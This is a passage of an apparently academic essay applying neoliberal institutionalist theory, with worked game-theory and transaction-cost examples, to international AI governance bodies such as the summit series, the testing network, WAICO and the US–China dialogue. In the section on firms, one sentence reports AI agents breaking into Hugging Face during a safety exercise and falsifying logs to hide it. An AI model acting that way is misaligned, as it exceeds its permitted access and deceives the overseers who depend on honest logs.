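# Neoliberal Institutionalism and International Cooperation on AI

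## The theory and the AI bodies it is applied to

Neoliberal institutionalism is a theory about why states cooperate. Its proponents argue that, even without a world government, self-interested governments reach and keep more agreements when institutions make bargaining easier and supply reliable information. The American political scientist Robert Keohane developed the core of the argument in a 1982 article and a 1984 book, using trade, money and oil as his main cases. The word "neoliberal" distinguishes the theory from the work of older liberal writers, who put their hopes in international law and organisation and whom critics accused of wishful thinking about motives. It does not refer to the economic policy of the same name.

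Keohane (1984) answers that accusation in *After Hegemony* by accepting his critics' premises. Like the realists, who explain world politics by power and conflict, he assumes that states are rational egoists: they pursue their own aims consistently and consider other states' welfare only where it affects their own. He then tries to show that the realists' pessimism about cooperation does not follow. If he is right, a government need not be altruistic to want an institution.

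Since 2023, governments have created summits, a testing network, a code of conduct, a human rights treaty and an intergovernmental organisation for AI. These institutions could do for AI what Keohane thought the postwar institutions did for trade if each step of his argument also holds for AI.

### Anarchy, harmony and discord

In this literature, anarchy means that no authority above states can enforce their agreements. Relations between states can still be orderly under anarchy. Canada and the United States, for example, trade peacefully across a long border. But while a court can seize the assets of a firm that breaks a contract, a government that breaks a treaty faces only the consequences other governments choose to impose.

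Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony, and thinks people confuse the two when they infer from anarchy that cooperation must be rare. Harmony exists where each side's policy, chosen without regard for the other, already helps the other. The standard example is the idealised competitive market, where everyone's pursuit of profit serves everyone else, so nobody needs to negotiate. Where harmony is missing, governments cooperate by changing what they would otherwise have done until each regards the other's actual policy as a help to its own aims. If they don't adjust their policies, or try and fail, the result is discord, in which each government sees the other's policy as an obstacle and holds the other responsible.

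Cooperation in this sense presupposes real or potential conflict. In trade, for example, countries as a whole gain from open markets, but industries that lose to imports press for protection. Governments grant it, and the costs fall on other countries. Discord therefore tends to precede cooperation even when the common gains are large.

The distinction sets a demanding test for cooperation on AI. Suppose a government tests its own companies' models for help with building weapons because it fears attacks at home. Its neighbours benefit too, but this is harmony, and an international declaration in favour of such testing changes nothing. Cooperation would require the government to test, delay or disclose something it otherwise would not have. Discord is easier to find. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, shortly before the American and Chinese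 presidents met in May 2026, the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing had blocked Meta from acquiring a Chinese-founded AI tool.

Keohane focuses on institutions called regimes, which are the principles, norms, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge in one area of policy. In the nuclear non-proliferation regime, the principle is that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, and the norm is that members should do nothing to assist it. Rules set out rights and duties in more detail, and procedures govern how members apply and change the rules. A regime differs from a single agreement. For example, governments made agreements to cut particular tariffs within the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar negotiating framework that was part of the trade regime.

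Scholars never quite settled how much regularity makes a regime. Haggard and Simmons (1987), in *Theories of International Regimes*, found that some writers counted any regular pattern of behaviour, while others insisted on multilateral agreements with explicit injunctions. The definition that the political scientist Stephen Krasner made standard, and that Keohane adopts, is based on converging expectations and falls somewhere between the two. Under the loosest usage, AI would already have a regime, because its recurring summits are a regular pattern, while under the strictest very little would count. Keohane's working criterion is more helpful than either. He looks for injunctions important enough to affect conduct and specific enough that an observer could identify a violation. A bare promise to develop AI responsibly is not specific enough, since nobody could say when a government had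 broken it.

### One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard illustration of failed cooperation is a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. A prosecutor questions two accomplices separately. In Keohane's version, each gets thirty days if both stay silent and a year if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves five years. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days.

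Two governments can face a prisoner's dilemma over AI. Suppose each promises to hold back its country's newest AI model until outside testers have examined it. A government cooperates by keeping the promise and defects by allowing an early release. If both cooperate, each receives the reward, R = 3. If both defect, each receives the punishment, P = 1. If only one defects, it receives the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the other receives the sucker's payoff, S = 0.

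| Payoffs (A, B) | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

In a single round, trusting B gives A no reason to cooperate. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's cooperation. A then expects 3p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + p, which is positive for every p and largest when A is certain that B will cooperate. Better information about B's good intentions therefore only increases A's incentive to cheat.

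The usual definition adds that 2R must exceed T + S, here 6 against 5, because otherwise the two could do better by taking turns at exploiting each other. (Keohane uses the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, which have the same order. His prose garbles this condition, but the matrix beside it has it right.)

Keohane concludes from the game that discord does not by itself prove that the players' interests were incompatible, since rational players can miss an outcome that both prefer. Romeo and Juliet, for example, wanted the same thing but died because a message never arrived. If outcomes always reflected interests, the First World War would have served the Austrian, German and Russian empires, yet none of them survived it.

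The prediction of mutual defection also assumes that nothing outside the game affects the players' payoffs. Keohane imagines that the two prisoners belong to the Mafia, which kills informers. Suppose confession carries an outside penalty c. With the payoffs above, defecting against a cooperator now yields 5 − c, and defecting against a defector yields 1 − c. Once c exceeds 2, silence is the better choice in both cases and the dilemma disappears, even though the players are as self-interested as before. Repeated play can have a similar effect because a partner can later punish a government for defecting. In the theory, institutions are arrangements that may also change what a government expects to follow from its choice.

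### From common interests to institutions

Earlier writers had mostly asked who would supply international regimes, and they usually answered that a dominant power would, as the United States had after 1945. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, asked instead why governments would want them. The answer is not obvious, because a regime is itself an agreement that takes effort to make, and governments could settle each matter as it arises without one.

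His answer begins with common interests. Keohane states that his theory applies only where enough of them exist for an agreement to leave every essential member better off. The United States and China do seem to share some interests on AI. TAG24 quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on a planned protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". But the overlap may be narrow. Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports the view of Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, that the modest results of the September 2026 summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

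Keohane next compares world politics to a failing market, in which people do not make deals that would benefit them all. He draws on the economist George Akerlof's account of used cars. Suppose that half the cars on sale are sound and worth $10,000 to a buyer, the other half are "lemons" worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer at most the average, $7,000, so an owner who wants at least $8,000 for a sound car keeps it. Soon only lemons are left, and offers fall to $4,000. A sale of the sound car at $9,000 would have benefited both sides, but it does not happen. A government that sincerely offers to restrain its AI developers is in the same position as the owner of a sound car. Its partners do not know whether it means the offer, so they give it less weight.

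Such markets go wrong partly because of transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, negotiating, monitoring and enforcing an agreement, but Keohane gives more weight to uncertainty. Besides the used-car problem, he describes moral hazard, where an agreement encourages carelessness, as when a large bank takes bigger risks because it expects the central bank to rescue it. He also worries about partners who sign in good faith but cannot deliver, and about schemes that attract the wrong members. For example, weak states have much to gain from sharing research but little to contribute, so the scheme fails if strong states stay away. A club for exchanging AI test results could easily fill up with governments that have no advanced models to test.

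Keohane argues that regimes can solve some of these problems. They give negotiators a permanent place to meet, rules that need not be renegotiated every time, and a common standard by which governments can judge one another's conduct. They also link issues. In his example, nuts-and-bolts makers in a GATT member country want import quotas. The quotas might be good politics on their own, but they violate GATT, so the government has to consider the effect on its semiconductor exports. Regimes do all this without enforcement from above. Keohane likens them to the tacit understandings among a few large firms in one industry, which no court would uphold but which let each firm predict what the others will do.

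Governments have reason to create a regime instead of making separate deals when those deals would be more burdensome than making the same deals within a shared framework and maintaining that framework. Keohane expects this when issues are numerous and so entangled that each bargain affects the others. Ad hoc agreements are enough when issues are few and distinct.

In the last step of the argument, rational egoists foresee these benefits and therefore build regimes and maintain them. Maintaining a regime is easier than building one, so once officials know their counterparts and information is flowing, members may prefer to keep an imperfect regime rather than work to replace it. Keohane used this argument to explain why trade and monetary institutions had outlasted the American dominance that produced them.

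This is a functional explanation, meaning that it explains an institution by the effects its founders expected it to have. Keohane acknowledges that an institution can perform a useful function yet exist for some other reason, and that another design might have worked as well or better. Natural selection removes what does not function, but states rarely disappear, so his explanation depends on the assumption that governments anticipated the benefits. Haggard and Simmons complained in 1987 that little research had examined whether regimes had any independent influence on state behaviour. The caution applies with some force to AI bodies, most of which are younger than the GATT was when it completed its early rounds. A network of testing institutes could reduce uncertainty, but this does not show that it has done so or that governments founded it for that purpose.

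### The Coase theorem turned round

Keohane makes his comparison with markets more precise by using the Coase theorem, which at first seems to count against his argument. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that, under certain conditions, private parties can bargain to an efficient solution when one harms another, whichever of them the law favours.

Keohane gives the example of a paint factory whose soot falls on a laundry's washing. The laundry can protect itself by drying indoors for $20,000, or the factory can stop the soot for $10,000. If the law makes the factory liable, it spends the $10,000 to avoid a $20,000 judgment. If the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can offer it, say, $15,000 to stop; the factory gains $5,000 and the laundry saves $5,000. The soot stops in either case, and the law determines who pays.

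Sovereignty works much like a law that favours the polluter, since states harmed by another state's conduct must either bear the harm or pay that state to stop. If Coase's reasoning carried over to international politics, they would pay whenever stopping the harm was worth the price. States could then cooperate under anarchy without regimes, and any remaining discord would be due to a real conflict of interest.

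Coase's theorem requires three conditions: a legal framework that settles liability, perfect information, and no transaction costs. World politics meets none of them. Keohane therefore inverts the theorem, using the missing conditions to identify what an institution might supply, namely some settled expectations about who owes what, better information, and lower transaction costs. A regime is worth having as an aid to agreement only if at least one of the three conditions is missing.

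In the laundry example, the gain from a deal is $10,000, the difference in cost between the two cures. If lawyers, meetings and inspections cost $12,000, the owners won't make a deal, although both would prefer one, and an onlooker might wrongly conclude that they had nothing to agree about. If a standing arbitration service cuts those costs to $3,000, a deal is worthwhile again because it leaves the owners $7,000 to share.

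Making bargaining easier does not always help, however. With three or more parties, there may be no stable bargain, because some member of any coalition can find a more attractive one elsewhere. If nothing impedes bargaining in that situation, the parties can keep renegotiating forever. Keohane concludes that regimes have to make some deals easier to reach and others harder, as GATT did when it discouraged discriminatory trade deals.

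### What Keohane leaves outside the theory

Keohane takes the demand for agreements as given. A government's reasons for wanting them depend on its leaders' perceptions, domestic politics and ideology, which he says the theory cannot account for. He gives the example of the United States, where internationalists have liked international organisations as instruments of policy and isolationists and nationalists have not. An election can therefore remove the demand for a regime even if the institution performs well and the uncertainties and transaction costs are unchanged.

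On Keohane's account, each member of a regime must expect to be at least as well off inside it as outside, given the constraints it already faces. Strong states can change those constraints before bargaining starts. Suppose a small country's independent AI industry is worth 4 to it, and joining a regime on a large country's terms would be worth 3, so it stays out. The large country then cuts off the small country's supply of advanced chips, which reduces the value of independence to 2. The small country now chooses to join, but ends up with 3 instead of its original 4. Keohane gives a milder historical example. During and after the Second World War, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and tightened its own hold on Middle Eastern oil, which made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for trade and money.

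Cooperation can also harm outsiders. Cartels and alliances are meant to harm non-members, and that harm can exceed what the members gain. Keohane stresses that regimes are not good in themselves. One of his examples of a regime aimed at others is the group of nuclear suppliers that formed in the 1970s to keep materials and knowledge from would-be nuclear powers. A similar group for AI chips or models could fit his argument completely and still leave most of the world worse off.

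Keohane also limits his promise of substantial cooperation to "the advanced market-economy countries", which in 1984 meant allies and trading partners. Realists reply that, among rivals who may one day fight each other, a state will refuse even a profitable bargain if the bargain strengthens its rival more.

### Firms know more than governments

Keohane takes governments as his main actors, though he does not exclude companies altogether. His survey of oil includes a regime that companies ran before 1939, under 1928 agreements that set where they could produce and how they should sell. (Haggard and Simmons thought the word "regime" unhelpful for the oil industry of 1945 to 1970, and explained the companies' behaviour in those years by supply conditions, market structure and national regulation.) But in his functional argument, governments make the promises and hold the information that others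 want.

Governments still make the decisions in AI diplomacy. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) followed United Nations and other meetings until mid-2025 and found that, although companies and civil society take part, states control the agenda, the negotiation and the implementation of mostly non-binding commitments. Companies, however, build the most capable models, run most of the tests on them and are usually first to learn what went wrong, because the initial evidence is on their servers. For example, VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

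This complicates a hotline between governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each first need a domestic system that obliges major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then a threshold for notifying the other side. If, for example, a company reports an incident to its government with probability 0.6, and the government passes the report on with probability 0.5, the other government would learn of three incidents in ten. If the government passed on every report, the figure would rise to six in ten, but raising it further would depend on domestic law, not diplomacy.

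The theory therefore needs some amendment. Keohane argued that open governments make more attractive partners because foreign officials can observe their deliberations and judge whether their promises are sincere. With AI, a government can be entirely open and still have little to reveal. It can also promise in good faith something that only a company can deliver, which raises Keohane's problem of the partner who signs an agreement but cannot carry it out. A company's own decision may also matter more to foreign security than any treaty does. TAG24 describes how the American developer Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from public release so that hackers could not exploit it. Other countries benefited without negotiating for this, but they would have had no agreement to invoke if the company had released the model.

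### The main AI bodies

Neoliberal institutionalism could be applied to many institutions. Natorski starts from a puzzle in a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI: governments, companies and organisations had produced hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles, but only a few states participated continuously in the most important initiatives.

The two newest arrangements centre on China. Beijing first proposed one of them, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). The founders signed on 16 July 2026. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) calls the founding agreement a treaty, which gives the body a firmer legal basis than most of its rivals. However, the summary in *29 countries sign agreement on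 establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, mentions a headquarters and broad aims but no duty concerning any AI model. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela.

The US–China dialogue on AI is not based on a treaty. The two presidents agreed to launch it in Beijing in May 2026, and in Washington that September they added a channel for communication about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) compares the two official texts: the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but both gave it the same task and set the next exchange for November or earlier. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese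 foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. More importantly, the White House announcement set no date for the channel to start work, and left open which incidents would justify its use and what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). By Keohane's criterion, the announcement contained no injunction that either government could yet violate.

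| Body | Date | Members | Legal force | Stated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Bletchley Park, November 2023; Seoul, May 2024; Paris, February 2025; New Delhi, February 2026 | Varies by meeting; 28 states and the EU endorsed the first declaration | None; political declarations | At first, to identify and reduce risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models; later also economic and social benefits |
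| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (until December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) | November 2024 | Ten founders: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | None | To develop and share methods for testing advanced AI |
| Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | The G7 states and the EU issued it; it addresses AI developers | Voluntary | To guide developers in assessing, reducing and reporting risks |
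| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | Open to the Council's 46 member states, the EU and other states | Treaty; binds its parties, and needs five ratifications to enter into force | To keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | General Assembly resolution of August 2025 | Panel: 40 experts in a personal capacity; Dialogue: all UN member states, with other participants | None; the panel's reports do not prescribe policy | Panel: to assess evidence on AI's risks and opportunities; Dialogue: to discuss governance |
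| World AI Cooperation Organization | Signature on 16 July 2026 | 29 founding states, among them Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Brazil | Treaty establishing an intergovernmental organisation | To promote cooperation and global governance, so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Dialogue: May 2026; channel: September 2026 | China and the United States | None; summit outcomes that each government published separately | To exchange views on risks and benefits, and to communicate about AI incidents |

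## How institutions lower the cost of reaching agreements

Governments spend money and officials' time on AI summits, networks and councils. On Keohane's account, this is justified if these bodies save more than they use by reducing transaction costs, which come from search, bargaining, monitoring and enforcement.

A government that wants foreign governments to warn it when criminals misuse an AI model first faces search costs. It has to find out which governments see the same danger, which ministry or institute in each is responsible, and who can authorize a deal. It then faces bargaining costs for drafting, translation, legal review, and the months each side spends holding out for better terms. Once the deal is in place, someone has to check whether the partners pass on what they learn, which adds monitoring costs. If a partner keeps silent, the government may respond by withholding its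 own warnings, and it then bears enforcement costs, including any harm it does to itself.

Institutions reduce some of these costs more readily than others. A regular meeting cuts search costs even if nobody prepares for it, and agreed procedures and standard clauses cut bargaining costs. Monitoring costs fall only if members share information they might prefer to keep private, as institutes in the International Network do when they test a model jointly. Individual governments still handle most enforcement.

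### Forty-five agreements or one

If ten governments all want warnings from one another, and each pair makes its own agreement, they need 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 agreements. If each costs 12 units to negotiate, the total is 540. One common agreement could replace them all, and although ten parties will negotiate for longer than two, it saves money or effort as long as it costs less than 540. The saving grows with membership, because an eleventh government would otherwise need ten more bilateral agreements instead of a single accession to the common one.

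Counting pairs of countries overstates the benefit of a common agreement when only a few pairs matter. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, point out that the capacity to develop and regulate AI is so concentrated that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. Three parties form only three pairs, so a common text would save them two negotiations at most. Policy differences are what keep them from agreeing. The EU favoured new regulation, the United States lighter regulation, and China a mixture of industry self-discipline and targeted rules. Common agreements therefore save more negotiation for the many countries that mainly use AI than for the few that build the most capable models.

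### When a forum pays for itself

Keohane argues that once a regime exists, each further issue costs less to settle than it would have without the regime. Suppose each separate agreement costs 12 units, but governments can set up a forum for 100, after which each agreement costs only 2. For n agreements, the total cost is 12n without the forum and 100 + 2n with it. The totals are equal when n = 100 / (12 − 2) = 10, so the forum lowers the total cost if governments reach more than 10 agreements.

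| Agreements | Cost without the forum | Cost with the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 110 |
| 10 | 120 | 120 |
| 20 | 240 | 140 |

Governments have to decide whether to set up the forum before they know how many agreements they will make or whether it will work. If they think there is an even chance that it will save nothing, the expected saving per agreement falls from 10 to 5, and they need twenty agreements to break even. Once they have spent the 100, they can't get it back, so they compare only the cost of the next agreement inside the forum (2) with its cost outside (12), which favours keeping even an imperfect forum. But a real secretariat also has to pay salaries, and if upkeep costs 20 a year, members have to conclude two agreements every year to cover it.

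Keohane's other claim is about issue density, his term for the number and importance of issues within one policy area. In a dense area, the value of handling issues together rises faster than the number of issues. If five issues all affect one another, negotiators have ten connections to manage; with ten issues, they have forty-five. A forum that covers all the issues also lets a government trade a concession on one for a concession on another.

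Linking issues can help or block an agreement. An understanding on AI safety between Washington and Beijing, for example, is linked to American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips. Roberts and colleagues note that at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation on AI governance. A forum can put both issues on one agenda, but that does not make either government willing to trade one for the other.

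It is also doubtful that AI as a whole is a dense policy area. Roberts and colleagues describe it as a set of loosely connected problems, and see little need for UN talks on autonomous weapons to be coordinated with technical standards for how businesses manage risk. If they are right, Keohane's argument supports a forum for each group of issues whose solutions depend on one another, rather than one organisation for all AI issues. Model testing and incident reporting probably form such a group, since both need common definitions of what is dangerous.

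### Summits compared with standing bodies

A summit that moves from country to country removes some of the work of reaching agreements. It brings ministers, officials and company executives together, which reduces search costs, and its closing date gives negotiators a deadline. But without a permanent secretariat, each host has to draw up a new guest list and agenda, and may change the topic. Negotiators who had spent months on frontier risks in 2023 could not count on resuming those talks in 2026.

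In the example, a summit might reduce the cost of an agreement from 12 to 9, while a body with staff, standing working groups and fixed procedures would reduce it to 2. The summit is also much cheaper to run. If it costs 15 to host, it breaks even with five agreements, but it has to produce them at every meeting. A summit can do better by setting up work that continues between meetings. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries agreed to commission an expert report on the state of the science, so later hosts did not have to devise one themselves.

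Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the formal structures of fifteen AI instruments and institutions. They gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The Bletchley and Seoul summits scored 2 out of 5, the International Network 3, and the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) 4. The researchers based these scores on public documents and acknowledge that they did not formally test whether other coders would agree.

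Even accurate scores would measure only a body's machinery, and a body with a good deal of machinery can still produce little. The Global Partnership on AI, which fifteen founding countries launched in 2020 to support the ethical adoption of AI, also scored 4. Yet Roberts and colleagues found in 2024 that its members had made little progress towards agreement on meaningful initiatives. In terms of the example, the forum has spent its 100 but has yet to produce its first few agreements.

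### Evidence of savings

If institutions make agreements easier to reach, negotiators should borrow from earlier texts and finish sooner. Negotiators on AI have certainly borrowed. After the OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, committed themselves to principles drawn from them. The G7 process that led to the Hiroshima code of conduct drew on work by the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and the G7 issued the code in the same year it opened the process.

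The G7's quick agreement fits Keohane's claim that institutions make agreements easier to reach, but the governments might have agreed quickly anyway. They also made agreement easier by leaving out what divided them. Roberts and colleagues report that even within the G7, disagreement over what kind of instrument to develop limited agreement to high-level measures. A fair test would compare how long the same members took to reach successive agreements of similar difficulty. Neither Roberts and colleagues nor Guey and colleagues make that comparison.

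A borrowed text can also be easy to agree on because it settles very little. All G20 members support the principle that AI should be fair, but Roberts and colleagues describe how the EU applied it by moving to ban facial recognition systems, while China, citing social stability, permitted systems that recognise ethnicity. After all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, fewer than a quarter worked with the agency to put its proposed policy tools into practice. In both cases, governments saved effort on drafting but postponed the harder work of agreeing on what the words required.

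### The cost of too many forums

Keohane compares having one forum with having none, but governments that want to discuss AI can now choose among dozens. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick call such an arrangement a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with different members and functions, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy has long worked this way, through treaties, scientific panels, development banks and coalitions of cities.

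Duplicate forums can cancel these savings. Suppose governments will make fourteen agreements, which would cost 168 to negotiate separately and 128 through one forum. If two rival forums each cost 100 and handle seven agreements, the total is 228, which is more than the cost with no forum.

Roberts and colleagues treat such dysfunction as a second-order cooperation problem, meaning one that comes from the institutions themselves, whereas first-order problems come from anarchy. In their account, the success of the postwar institutions helped cause it. Decolonisation brought many more states into negotiations, closer economic ties gave them harder problems to solve, and old organisations adapted slowly. Governments responded by founding new organisations, whose mandates overlapped with those of the old ones.

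Overlap also encourages forum shopping, in which a government or company chooses whichever body will treat it most favourably. Roberts and colleagues give the example of technical standards for AI, on which at least four international organisations have been active. If regulators and customers accept any of several standards for the same product, a company will choose the cheapest to meet, and the work that went into the stricter ones is largely wasted. Klein and Patrick add that dissatisfied governments can also create rival bodies that undermine the existing ones. They think this is especially common between adversaries such as the United States and China.

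Klein and Patrick expect a regime complex for AI and see advantages in it. Different institutions can work on different problems at once, and governments can agree informally where a treaty would take years. They can also choose members to suit the task, and narrow coalitions with shared aims and relevant expertise may move with "greater dispatch" than a universal body. Specialised groups can also cost less to set up. If, for example, a group costs 20 units to set up and saves 10 on each agreement, it breaks even after two agreements, and governments could found five such groups for the 100 units that one large forum would cost. The saving disappears only if the groups do the same work.

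### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's new organisation, WAICO, tests both arguments because its founders moved quickly and added another body to a crowded field. When Guey and colleagues scored it in June 2026, it came joint last of their fifteen cases, with 1 point out of 5. It had a host city and a statement of purpose, but nobody had specified who would fund it or make its decisions. The agreement that governments signed in July provides for everything on Guey and colleagues' list, although members still have to settle the scale of contributions.

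Magliveras (2026) describes the terms of an AI organisation with a Secretariat in Shanghai. All states may apply to join, whatever their political system, and a Council of the members takes decisions. One of the organisation's functions is to match supply and demand for AI among members, which would reduce search costs. Another is to align national strategies and technical standards. The voting rule should reduce the bargaining costs of doing so. Members seek consensus first, but if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, so a single government cannot hold out for better terms. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and if all 20 vote, 14 can carry a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds.) Because 14 is less than half the membership, the saving in bargaining costs may be illusory if the other 15 members ignore the decision.

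WAICO would do less to lower the other costs. Sytnik (2026), in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, notes that the organisation has no standing, independent body of scientific experts, and that members are to settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, also finds no limit on the share of the budget that one donor may provide. A large donor could reduce what other members pay and gain influence over the organisation's work in return.

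WAICO's founders signed the agreement creating it within a year of Beijing's first proposal. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. By contrast, Magliveras counted no ratifications of the Council of Europe's convention on AI almost two years after it opened for signature. But WAICO may have been easier to agree on because its members take on little beyond an annual contribution, while parties to the convention have to write its requirements into domestic law.

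Small numbers do not explain how quickly the WAICO agreement was reached. The BRICS group has only eleven members and, by Sytnik's account, still has no permanent AI institution of its own. Seven of them signed the WAICO agreement, while India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates stayed out. China got a larger body by proceeding with whoever was willing. Klein and Patrick see this as the advantage of choosing members, but the drawback is that no G7 or EU country is among the founders. Lower transaction costs do not necessarily explain why others joined, either. By 12 August, China's foreign minister was speaking of 38 founding states, but Beijing had also promised 5,000 training places to developing countries and a weather-warning system to 30 countries.

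The evidence on overlapping memberships is mixed. Kenya helped to found the International Network and also signed the WAICO agreement. These memberships need not conflict, since the Network tests advanced models and WAICO mainly promotes access to AI. Kazakhstan is in a more awkward position. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology coalition, and then became a founder of WAICO. According to Sytnik, Washington has since drafted a warning that states which also join the competing Chinese system could lose their place in the coalition. The WAICO agreement permits dual membership, but if the United States adopts the warning, governments will have to consider that joining one forum could mean losing the other. Critics of forum shopping usually object that governments have too much choice, but in this case pressure from rival sponsors could restrict it too much.

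Overlap would waste less effort if institutions reused each other's texts, as the G20 did with the OECD's principles. Magliveras thinks rules drafted in WAICO could enter the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the WAICO agreement lists convergence with the UN process as one of the organisation's functions. Guey and colleagues see an obstacle because UN bodies combine development with human rights, while WAICO's founding statements put sovereignty and development first. Negotiators could copy passages on training and access almost unchanged, but would have to renegotiate any that concerned rights.

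## Shared definitions and thresholds as focal points

Even in a good forum, governments that all want an agreement can fail to reach one, because several versions may be better than no agreement and each government may prefer a different one. An institution can help by making one version stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a version a focal point, a solution that parties settle on because each expects the others to settle on it.

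In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had arranged no place or time and could not communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Many other places would have done as well, but trains from New Haven arrive at that station, so each respondent could guess that the others would think of it. Round numbers work similarly. Schelling remarks that a car salesman who calculates his lowest price as $2,507.63 is practically asking the customer to knock off the $7.63.

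### A choice between two definitions

Suppose governments A and B both want a single definition of an "advanced" AI model, so that companies do not have to prepare two sets of documents. A prefers definition X, which resembles its own law, and B prefers Y for the same reason. A common definition is worth 3 to the government that prefers it and 2 to the other. If they choose different definitions, neither gains anything.

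| Payoffs (A, B) | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither government wants to cheat once they have agreed. If B expects A to use X, B gets 2 by using X and 0 by using Y. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing, and the hard part is choosing between X and Y.

Without a focal point, each government has to guess what the other will choose. Let p be the probability that A chooses X. B then expects 2p from X and 3(1 − p) from Y. B is willing to randomize only if these are equal, which happens when p = 0.6. By the same reasoning, B chooses Y with probability 0.6. These probabilities form the game's mixed equilibrium, in which neither government can gain by changing its own. Both choose X with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and both choose Y with the same probability, so they coordinate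 48% of the time. Each government's expected payoff is 0.24 × 3 + 0.24 × 2 = 1.2. If a focal point leads both to choose X, B gets 2 instead of 1.2, even though it would prefer that both choose Y.

Schelling tested the same payoffs with "heads" and "tails" as the options and heads favouring A. Of 22 people in A's position, 16 chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 in B's position. People usually say "heads" first, and this was enough to make most of the B players accept the bargain that was worse for them. Heads was still a weak focal point, since random pairs of these players would match only 58% of the time and earn an average of about 1.66 for A and 1.25 for B.

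### Deciding what counts as a breach

Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast applied Schelling's idea to institutions in *Ideas, Interests, and Institutions* (1993). They thought Keohane had explained why governments want an agreement but not how they choose among the many that would benefit them all. Their case was the European Community's internal market. In 1979, the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing less alcohol than German law required. The European Commission turned the ruling into a general principle, mutual recognition, under which a product that is legal in one member state can normally be sold in the others. Governments could have opened the market in other ways, such as by negotiating a common standard for every product. The ruling drew their attention to mutual recognition, and the Court could decide whether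 a government had broken the rule.

That second service also matters in a Prisoner's Dilemma, such as the earlier one over holding back new AI models for testing. Suppose one government thinks the promise covers only models above a certain size, while the other thinks it also covers models a tenth as large. A company in the first country releases a model between those two sizes without holding it back. Its government believes it has kept the promise, but the other sees a breach and retaliates. Both end up with a payoff of 1 instead of 3, although neither meant to defect, and a shared threshold would have prevented this.

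Garrett and Weingast expected focal points to matter most where the possible agreements divide the gains in similar ways. Garrett himself had argued a year earlier that the rules of the internal market suited its most powerful members, France and Germany.

### The OECD's definition of an AI system

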